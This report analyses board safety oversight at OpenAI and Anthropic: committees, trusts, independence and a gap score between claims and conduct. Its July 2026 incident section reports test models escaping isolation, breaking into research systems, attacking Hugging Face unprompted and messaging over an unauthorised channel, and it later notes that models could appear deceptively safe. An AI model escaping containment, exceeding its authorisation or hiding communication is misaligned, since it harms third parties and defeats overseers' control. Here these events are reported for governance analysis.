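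The committee's power depends on what counts as a safety or security matter, and OpenAI has not published its definition or the contract. If the definition covers only releases, the committee has no veto over how the company tests a model beforehand or whether employees can use it in their work. The agreements describe the committee's remit as covering both the development and deployment of models, which suggests a broader definition. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to settle the question by publishing the contract and the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

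The report finds that OpenAI complies with five of the 20 concessions, including the committee's power to halt releases, and presumes it complies with eight more. It calls three "potentially noncompliant". These concern whether directors put the mission first on safety, whether the company gives the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and whether a majority of the company's directors are independent. The other four are partly met, unclear or not yet due.

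### Directors on both boards

When the lawyers wrote their report, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit was therefore relying on the company's directors to oversee the company. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their two sets of duties, but they still have to decide for themselves which duty comes first when the two conflict.

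Altman is the only employee on either board, so the other directors pass the simplest test of independence. But Not For Private Gain argues that most of them have business ties to OpenAI or other interests in the industry. David Vélez and Robin Vince, for example, joined both boards in July 2026, and each runs a company that OpenAI features on its website as a customer.

Stock-exchange tests might not disqualify either of them. Vince runs the bank BNY, which had revenue of about $18.6 billion in 2024. Under the New York Stock Exchange's limit of 2% of revenue, BNY could pay OpenAI about $370 million a year and Vince would still count as independent. OpenAI isn't listed and sets its own standard, which it has not published.

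Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, has a more basic objection. Gioino reports his view that Altman chose the current board, which would make its members co-opted directors even if they have no ties to the business. This slightly overstates Altman's role, because D'Angelo was on the board that dismissed him. Fried expects the current directors to behave sensibly in the near term, but he worries about what their successors, whom nobody can yet identify, might do over several decades.

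### Who does the committee's work

The committee's members are part-time directors, and the subject is highly technical. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. Under an agreement that is also private, the company must supply the Foundation with people and resources free of charge, so the committee may have help that outsiders can't see.

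Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial as Kolter. When asked whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, he replied that the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The lawyers take this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't think of the nonprofit as an overseer. Taylor may only have meant that the nonprofit doesn't run a laboratory, which is true and closer to what he was asked.

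OpenAI's board safety committee learns most of what it knows from the company's own safety teams, whose organisation is in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the two sides agree that separate leaders now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk. Constantin's original article concluded that no single team has an overall view any more. OpenAI replied that all these leaders report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. If so, the committee can still ask one person about all these subjects, though that person is a company executive.

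### Two delayed releases

Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued the company and Altman and lost before a jury in May 2026. Kolter testified at the trial that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said that many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the release, and that management had not pushed back.

Delaying a release is better evidence of substantive governance than a charter or a count of meetings, because delays are expensive when rivals release new models every few weeks. A board's informal requests also matter because much of its influence never appears in a vote.

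Kolter's account leaves out details, however, and the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI changed anything in the meantime. A three-month delay for engineers to fix a fault would show real authority, unlike a routine four-day wait for a missing test result. The absence of pushback is also hard to interpret, because managers may accept that the committee has the last word, or the committee may have asked only for things that managers could easily grant.

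### The July 2026 security incident

The most serious failure during the committee's oversight involved unreleased OpenAI models. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped the environment meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was running the models with reduced safeguards so that it could test their cyber abilities fully.

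OpenAI staff had seen warnings. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's technical report and press coverage, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May. On 27 June employees linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, which the company repaired before resuming testing three days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that a system for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on these tests. The company took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, which Hugging Face had by then made public.

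The lawyers conclude that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack. Hindsight makes the June decision look worse than it may have seemed at the time, as it does with the archaeologists' reports on Juukan Gorge. But the June warning was specifically about the test that went wrong, so nobody needed to pick it out from many others.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether any of this reached the committee before the attack. The power to halt releases would not have helped, because the harm came from testing. The committee would have needed to know about the earlier escapes and have authority over the tests.

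OpenAI has called the incident a potential "warning shot" for loss of control over AI. It published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also said that the committee would oversee the company's own investigation. This is a proper role for the committee but an awkward one, since a thorough investigation would have to cover what the committee itself knew and did. Rio Tinto's directors were in the same position when they reviewed the destruction at Juukan Gorge.

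On 18 August OpenAI announced new safeguards, slowed some of its training and promised to update its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. The framework dated from April 2025, so it didn't mention the nonprofit's separate board or the committee's power to require safety measures. It also left the safeguards for the most dangerous class of models to be worked out later. By August the company had made a preliminary finding that its next model, Astra, might belong to that class.

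Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into other organisations' systems during tests, though it describes OpenAI's incident as arguably the most serious.

### A critic joins the committee

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano is a leading researcher in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government body that tests frontier models. In his government role, he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

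Christiano has a vote on the nonprofit Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's. The restructuring agreements required that by late October a second director, besides Kolter, serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Christiano's appointment appears to meet that requirement just before the deadline.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He says these figures express his beliefs and don't come from a precise model. He also says that his joining the board is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge all developers by "externally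 verifiable behavior and results".

OpenAI has put a specialist in the relevant danger on the responsible committee, which BP had not done by the time of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. A director who publicly doubts the company's safety is also unlikely to have been chosen for being agreeable. But a respected critic makes a company look better whether or not the other directors follow his advice. Christiano's own standard sensibly addresses this problem, but outsiders can apply it only if OpenAI publishes more about the committee's decisions.

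### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and two other advisory groups. In it they deny wrongdoing and warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

Their explanations differ. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and the letter says he tried to follow rules the company was still writing. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable. The letter says he discussed this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter,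 she had asked for that access to be removed, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

OpenAI, by contrast, said that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that the decision followed an investigation and had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) collects both sides from earlier press reports. Any company may dismiss people who leak confidential information, but the researchers say they did not. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right without the evidence from the investigation.

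The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Employees who can't tell what they may say are likely to say less, and part-time directors need staff who will tell them about problems. Balesni's conversations with board members suggest that some staff could reach directors without going through the chief executive. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would also help the company, because it could point to the rule an employee had broken.

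The letter also asks OpenAI to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor. Researchers can often read a model's written reasoning and look for signs of trouble, but the letter says this is getting harder. It also asks the company to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside it. The researchers feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal as a reason to abandon that promise.

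OpenAI has at least started on the second. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They include METR and Apollo Research, where Balesni was a founding member. The protocols cover conversations with employees, dispute resolution and publication. Such assessors could give the committee a source of information that management doesn't control, provided that they report to the committee as well as to the managers they are assessing.

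### The November review rules

In September OpenAI had already called for written safety documentation before certain frontier training runs continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* takes the idea of a safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI said it was working towards full safety cases, and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

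OpenAI published this on 28 September, during a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models. The pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and ended on 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, sets out the rules that followed. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

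The first of these reviews happens at a stage that a veto over releases doesn't cover. But it comes after training and early testing, and the July attack happened during a test. The rules address that earlier stage through their restrictions on training and internet access.

The effect on the committee depends largely on who carries out the reviews. If managers do, the committee's formal power stays the same, but a written safety case gives its members something to question. They could ask what evidence would have changed the conclusion, or how the case accounts for the last time a model escaped. BP's safety committee also received a regular report, but that report contained no figures for the most important risks.

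### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tries to influence safety through the choice of directors. Directors of an ordinary company tend to put shareholders' financial interests first because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue them. When Anthropic introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued that this works badly if a company's product could greatly help or harm people who never deal with the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may take those people into account, but that status gives the public no way to make them do so.

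Anthropic therefore created a new kind of shareholder, a trust designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust owns a special class of shares whose only significant right is to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The board picked the first trustees, including Christiano. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

The trust was meant to give Anthropic's leaders reason to act carefully when the stakes were highest, for example by testing a model for catastrophic risks even if a rival might release one first. Anthropic did not expect it to intervene in everyday business. The trust has a right to advance notice of certain major actions, but it doesn't approve models, so if it objects to a release, it has to act through the directors it elected.

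Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, says that the trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board's authorised members. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

A trust with the right to elect a majority of a board may still not have one. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the company's board as it stood in early October. The trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one empty since a director resigned in May. That left the trust's three directors and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the two groups had disagreed about a release, the trust's directors would have lost. The trust can gain a majority by filling the seat, but five months is a long time to leave it empty.

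The three directors the trust had elected were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. They know how to run large organisations, but none comes from AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looks like a good corporate governance body, not an AI safety body. Its newest trustee is Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

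Anthropic could fairly answer that the directors' job is to decide when safety justifies a large sacrifice, and that experienced outsiders can do this with expert advice. Companies in Narasimhan's industry routinely delay or abandon products that fail safety trials.

The structure Anthropic described in 2023 has no board safety committee. The full board makes the most important decisions, and management makes the detailed ones. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate, then inform the board and the trust before the release. The directors have a chance to object, but unlike OpenAI's committee, they don't have to approve the release first.

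### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called its Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment and allowed sufficiently large majorities of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls this a safeguard for shareholders and says that the required majority rises over time, as the technology grows more powerful.

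Critics soon questioned how much the trust's powers mattered if shareholders could remove them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* noted that Anthropic had not published the size of the majority needed. Three years later, loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that would let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the override terms must be in the trust agreement, which was still private shortly before the listing.

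Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter think the override is the best part of the design. Their paper, which Gioino describes, examines what happened at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights, which the directors had tried to prevent, and later spun off its whole ice-cream business.

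Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where directors dismissed Altman, reportedly in part over safety, but he ended up back in charge and they left the board. They argue that guardians who know investors can remove them will push for safety but avoid a fight they would lose. That restraint may well preserve the trust, but it also means the trust would be weakest in decisions where safety measures are most expensive, which are the decisions Anthropic created it for. Fried acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the arrangement under pressure.

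The listing has changed who could win such a fight. Anthropic's seven founders now control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that without such a share, the founders' modest economic stakes would give them little say once the public could invest.

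All other shareholders together have 49.9% of those votes. If an override counted votes in the same way, outside investors could not reach a majority without the founders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees, who hold another special class of shares, side with them. So the main check on the trust appears to have moved from investors to the founders and employees. That protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors as long as the founders are committed to it, but offers much less protection if the founders want to take a risk that the trust opposes. Mowshowitz adds that the trust would take control once enough founders had left.

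The founders' votes also make Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Such companies need not have a majority of independent directors, although the trust could still elect an independent majority.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the company's directors | The Foundation elects all of them | The trust elects a majority; the founders have 50.1% of the votes for the rest |
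| What directors must consider in safety decisions | Only the mission | Shareholders' finances, the people affected and the public benefit |
| Who can halt a release | A committee of the Foundation's board | Management, or the board as a whole |
| Known use of the power | Two formal delays, and others after requests for information | Fried considers the trust untested |

Commercial pressure will probably test Anthropic's arrangement first. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors find out whether the authority to pause a release would still hold if the company missed a revenue target. OpenAI may soon face the same test, since it reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI then asked the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement.

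### Other developers

The other large American developers mostly add AI to the work of existing committees. Microsoft's board assigns responsible AI to its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which also handles the company's sustainability commitments. Shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent, proposed in 2024 that the audit and compliance committee's charter expressly include AI, but the board opposed the change. Meta's closest equivalents are its audit and risk committee and its privacy and product compliance committee. The risk framework that Elon Musk's xAI published in 2025 relies on individual "risk owners" inside the company.

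These arrangements resemble the broad remits of many sustainability committees. A director on Microsoft's committee may have to consider carbon targets, human rights and AI at the same meeting.

### What the law asks of boards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance for carrying it out, but the law lets each company decide what part directors play. Companies must also let employees report dangers anonymously. At least every quarter, they must share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses.

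The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can lower its legal risk by promising less, much as a company can lower its gap score by disclosing less. Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of doing this. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Its older Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the new one says OpenAI "may" seek their input and applies mainly to released models. The older framework remained in effect, so OpenAI had not withdrawn its stronger promises, but it had left them out of the document that exposes it to penalties.

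New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Neither state requires a board safety committee.

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to make the board in its supervisory role, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. They also agree to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The commitment on resources is directly relevant to OpenAI's committee, because critics have found no sign that the committee has any staff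 of its own.

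## What the greenwashing evidence predicts for AI safety committees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has existed for about two and a half years, and few other frontier AI developers have a comparable body, so there is far too little history for a panel study. Sustainability committees have a much longer record, so it makes sense to use that record to make predictions about AI safety committees, and to decide in advance which events would prove those predictions wrong.

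| Prediction | Strength of the greenwashing evidence | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A committee improves disclosure more reliably than conduct | Moderate | Developers with a committee publish more but have as many serious incidents | Incidents fall faster at developers with a committee |
| Who chose the directors matters more than formal independence | Weak to moderate | Directors chosen by outsiders hold up more releases | Directors chosen by the chief executive hold up just as many |
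| Expertise and direct information matter more than the number of members | Weak on expertise, moderate on information | A committee catches more problems after gaining an expert or a direct line to staff | An expert, well-informed committee does no better than a large, uninformed one |
| Dissent is rare but informative | Weak | Objections are few, and the models concerned have serious faults | Objections bear no relation to faults |
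| Outside checks find what committees miss | Moderate but indirect | Assessors report serious problems the committee had not acted on | Assessors find only problems the committee was already handling |
| Directors are stricter when outsiders punish leniency | Fairly strong | Delays become more common after new penalties or a scandal | Delays are just as common without outside pressure |

### Disclosure and conduct

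The expectation that committees improve disclosure more than conduct comes mainly from emissions studies. Morrison and colleagues found more clean-energy initiatives but no clear fall in emissions at companies with a committee, and Driss and colleagues found better emissions reporting. However, Meqbel and colleagues found better emissions performance, and the data are too noisy to rule out a useful effect.

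OpenAI has published a lot about safety since its committee began, but California and the European Union started asking developers for such publications in the same period. The most obvious comparison, between OpenAI and Anthropic, goes against the prediction. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic, whose published structure has no board safety committee, received a B+ for information sharing, while OpenAI received a B−. Anthropic may have been more open from the start, and a comparison of two companies can't settle the question.

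Serious incidents are rare, so researchers also need an outcome that changes sooner. Studies of polluters used spending on cleaner equipment, and studies of AI developers could use the share of computing power and staff devoted to safety. Guo and Wang found that companies forced to adopt independent boards spent more on workplace safety, so a safety committee with real influence should raise that share well before researchers could detect a change in incidents.

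### Who chose the directors

Yu et al. and Ghitti et al. reached opposite conclusions about formal independence, so there is good reason to doubt that it predicts much. It still has some value, since injuries fell at the companies Guo and Wang studied. The main evidence for looking at who chose the directors comes from Hasan et al., who found more greenwashing at companies with more co-opted directors. This is a correlation, and long-serving chief executives could explain it.

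OpenAI's record doesn't fit the prediction well. D'Angelo is the only committee member who sat on the board that dismissed Altman. The others joined while Altman was chief executive, so they count as co-opted. Yet Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay.

The usual measure does not work at Anthropic, because Amodei has run the company from the start, so every director joined under him. Researchers would have to record who nominated each director instead. Even that is complicated, because trustees must consult the chief executive and the company's directors before appointing new trustees, according to the trust's lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. This gives Anthropic's leaders some say in who oversees them.

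### Expertise and information

The inquiries into BP and Rio Tinto are the best evidence on the information directors receive, because they established which facts failed to reach the directors. The evidence on expertise is weaker. Asad and colleagues found only small differences, and Taiwanese companies with more experts on their committees emitted more. The evidence on committee size is inconsistent, since Gull and colleagues reported opposite results in two papers.

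OpenAI's earlier board may have had the same problem as BP's committee. Fortune (2026) reports that former directors testified at the Musk trial that Altman had misled them. If they were right, the board that dismissed Altman had plenty of formal power but poor information.

A channel for staff complaints could help, and the Future of Life Institute has scored companies' whistleblowing policies. OpenAI received 10 out of 10 for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, and Anthropic received 0. OpenAI scored only 3 and Anthropic 5 on whether an independent person, ideally attached to the board, receives and handles reports. An OpenAI employee may therefore be able to report the chief executive without much assurance that someone independent will handle the report.

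Anthropic's trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, according to its lawyers. The company may refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. This right is broad, but Rio Tinto's directors could also have asked about Juukan Gorge and didn't know they needed to. Expertise helps people know what to ask. The trustees include the economist Ben Bernanke, whose judgement Anthropic expects to help it anticipate AI's effects on workforces and economies. His experience as an economist is less useful for judging whether a test environment can contain a model.

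Christiano's arrival on OpenAI's committee in September is a poor before-and-after test, because within three months OpenAI also paused its most advanced training, rewrote its review rules and announced that outside assessors would work inside the company.

### Dissent

The evidence that dissent is informative comes mostly from Chinese boards, where Ma, Li and colleagues found that independent directors objected more often when greenwashing was severe. Directors elsewhere may behave differently.

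Some AI companies have also had ethics boards, which advise a company but are separate from its board of directors. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the one at Axon, which makes Taser weapons. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members publicly resigned. Their resignations gave outsiders a clear warning but effectively ended the board after three years. Axon later set up another, which advises on a limited number of products.

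OpenAI's two formal delays are rare events, but too little is public to show whether they were informative. More is known about the company's decision in September 2026 not to release its Astra model. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). If the committee was behind that decision, it would be strong evidence that the committee can influence a major product. If managers decided alone, they may have been cautious themselves or expected the committee to refuse.

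### Outside checks and outside pressure

No greenwashing study has directly compared a committee with an outside checker. The indirect evidence is that boards appear less effective when researchers use pollution data instead of ratings. Outside checks also need enforcement. Peng and colleagues found that greenwashing in China initially increased as air-quality monitoring spread, while enforcement was still limited.

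The July attack fits the prediction because Hugging Face made it public before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (International Business Times, 2026) describes a Senate investigation of OpenAI, which could establish what the committee knew beforehand.

Before the attack, almost no AI company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. They also found that testers were less independent where developers offered to pay them, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders had completed their tests only after a period of broad internal use.

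OpenAI itself wants compulsory independent assessment and evaluations before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats went further, asking Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep a pause on the company's models until independent oversight existed. They evidently didn't think the committee already provided that oversight.

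The evidence that directors respond to outside pressure is stronger because it comes from several kinds of research. Institutional investors mattered in Qiu's panel study, Guo and Wang's natural experiment, the study of national board reforms and the Rio Tinto case. But an AI developer's investors may want faster releases, and directors who respond to them would be more lenient. The attorneys general and California's penalties press directors to be stricter. Researchers could test this by checking whether the committee became stricter after the 2025 agreement, but they would need the dates of OpenAI's delays.

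### Where the comparison with sustainability committees breaks down

Most sustainability committees review policies and reports, whereas OpenAI's committee can stop a release, so the greenwashing evidence probably understates what OpenAI's committee could achieve. Few other developers have given directors this power. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives, and one of its reviewers noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment. A veto also works only if directors are suspicious enough to use it. Harris and Raviv's argument implies that directors who believe the average model is safe may approve every model.

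OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety. This may not make them stricter than directors who also answer to shareholders, because a mission can justify releasing a model as well as delaying it. According to the lawyers for Anthropic's trust, the company's founders believe it can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A director who accepts that argument could vote to release a risky model and sincerely believe that the release helps safety.

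AI safety lacks a good measure, which makes symbolic oversight more likely. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every company, but safety tests differ between developers and cover only the dangers somebody has thought to test for. Schuett and colleagues also warn that future systems might deceptively appear safe during testing. Managers can therefore choose favourable measures, as BP did with its injury rates, and directors will find it harder to prove the managers wrong.

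The small number of developers makes all the predictions hard to test statistically. With nine companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 before researchers can distinguish it from chance at the usual 5% level, and most of the associations between boards and greenwashing are far weaker. It is less clear how having so few developers affects the committees. Reporters and regulators can watch a handful of companies closely, but each company also fears losing ground to a few known rivals, and even a strict committee can't stop a competitor's release. Christiano thinks frontier developers can do a lot alone, but that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination.

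One failure at a developer could also outweigh many good decisions. Suppose each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a committee halves it (both figures are invented). Over 100 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

*without the committee: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%*

*with the committee: 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ = 4.9%*

A small reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe would be extremely valuable, so a safety committee could be well worth having even if its effect would seem disappointing in a study of emissions. But a catastrophe is unlikely with or without a committee, so a clean record provides almost no evidence about whether the committee works. A committee that judges 99 models correctly and one incorrectly may still have failed, because that one error could lead to a catastrophe.

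### Whether boards can restrain developers

Legal scholars disagree about whether safety-minded directors are likely to do too little or too much. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, took OpenAI's dismissal and reinstatement of Altman as a warning about how little they can do. According to Matteo Gatti's review in Jotwell, Tallarita argues that profit tends to prevail over safety when enough money is at stake. A company can write rules to resist that pressure, but its staff can leave. Microsoft had no formal control over OpenAI, yet it could have acquired much of what made the company valuable by hiring Altman and the employees.

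Tallarita thinks tighter rules would also scare off investors and send money to companies that were vaguer about whether safety or profit came first. Anthropic's experience is mixed evidence for this. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentator's blog post, notes that in February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion and removed its commitment to pause development from its safety policy. Given the size of the investment, investors evidently didn't mind the trust. The timing of the policy change fits Tallarita's argument, but it doesn't show that investors caused the change.

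Finally, because no contract can foresee everything, corporate law gives somebody the right to decide when the unexpected happens. That right is useless if nobody can control the AI system or switch it off. Tallarita still recommends choosing directors with different viewpoints and more distance from the company, and rewarding them for the time they put in and for open discussion. But he wants governments to take over with legal controls like those for nuclear proliferation. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes him as conceding that good governance "can help in the transitional phase".

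Gatti explains why boards serve investors better than they serve the public. Directors can have wide discretion because executives' pay, the threat of a takeover and competition for jobs all push managers towards higher share prices, but no comparable forces push them towards safety. Gatti therefore favours more specific contracts, and OpenAI's concessions to the attorneys general are a step in that direction.

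Directors can also do too much, according to Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it nearly wiped out the company's investors, and several of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. They find the same pattern at Ben & Jerry's, where the directors tried to end certain sales and the dispute made those sales permanent. Two cases can't show how often such interventions backfire, but they do show that directors can act dramatically and still fail. Delaying a model and asking for more evidence is a much safer way for directors to use their power.

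Schuett and colleagues are more hopeful, although they discuss ethics boards rather than committees of directors. They see a trade-off between power and information. A company can give an outside body binding authority by contract, but outsiders take longer to learn how the company works. An internal body learns this more easily, but management can disband it. OpenAI's committee partly avoids this trade-off because it has authority by contract and most of its members also sit on the company's board. However, Schuett and colleagues note that a company can still break such a contract and accept the legal liability.

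They also warn that a company's other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it. Their argument is based on examples, and they don't measure any effect, so the paper is more useful as a guide to designing a committee than as evidence that one will work.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who used this power when they voted to dismiss Altman, don't think it is enough. TIME quotes them as writing that private companies must not be left in sole control of how AI reaches society. Their view deserves some weight because they had tried to restrain an AI developer as members of its board.

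### Measuring the gap between safety claims and conduct

The AI Safety Index is a natural source for a gap score because it grades disclosure and results separately. The information-sharing grade covers what a company tells the public and governments about its models, risks and incidents. The current-harms grade covers outsiders' tests of the models, serious incidents and other evidence of harm. The table converts each grade to points (a B+ is 3.3 and a C is 2.0) and applies the greenwashing formula.

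| Company | Information sharing | Current harms | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | B− | 0.2 |
| OpenAI | B− | C | 0.3 |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C | 0.3 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | 0.3 |
| Z.ai | D | C− | −1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | C− | −1.0 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | D− | D− | −0.3 |
| Mistral | D− | F | 0.4 |

xAI has the widest positive gap, which agrees with the index's finding that its leaders' reassuring messages diverge from its conduct. But the index makes the same criticism of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their gaps are no wider than Meta's. Small changes in grading also matter a lot. If the reviewers had given OpenAI a C+ for current harms, its gap would have dropped from 0.3 to 0.1.

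The grades also give companies credit, under information sharing, for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, though neither helps the public learn much about a model. The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures.

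The overall grade would be a worse choice for studying boards, because one of its six parts rewards governance structure, so a company could improve its grade by creating a committee that did nothing. Greenwashing researchers had the same problem with commercial ratings.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades developers' risk management, measures the quality of their commitments. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, when the company made its safety thresholds less precise, and to 1.7 a year later. This score can move in the opposite direction from a gap score, which compares what a developer promises with what it does. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its promises became weaker, but a gap score could have improved because the company had less to live up to. Researchers therefore need to record both how much a developer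 promises and how much of it the developer does.

A better measure would compare each promise with conduct on the same subject. The Future of Life Institute comes close to doing this for whistleblowing. It scored OpenAI's policy at 5.4 out of 10, Google's at 5.6 and Meta's at 4.7, but its reviewers found that all three companies' treatment of whistleblowers was inconsistent with their policies. Meta, for example, had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. This comparison can mislead, because a company can have a clean record when its staff are too frightened to complain.

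Dates would be harder to manipulate. Researchers could check a promise to test models before deployment against the day employees first used each model, or a promise to report incidents against the day outsiders discovered them. New York's 72-hour reporting rule could supply some of these dates from January 2027, if the state publishes them.
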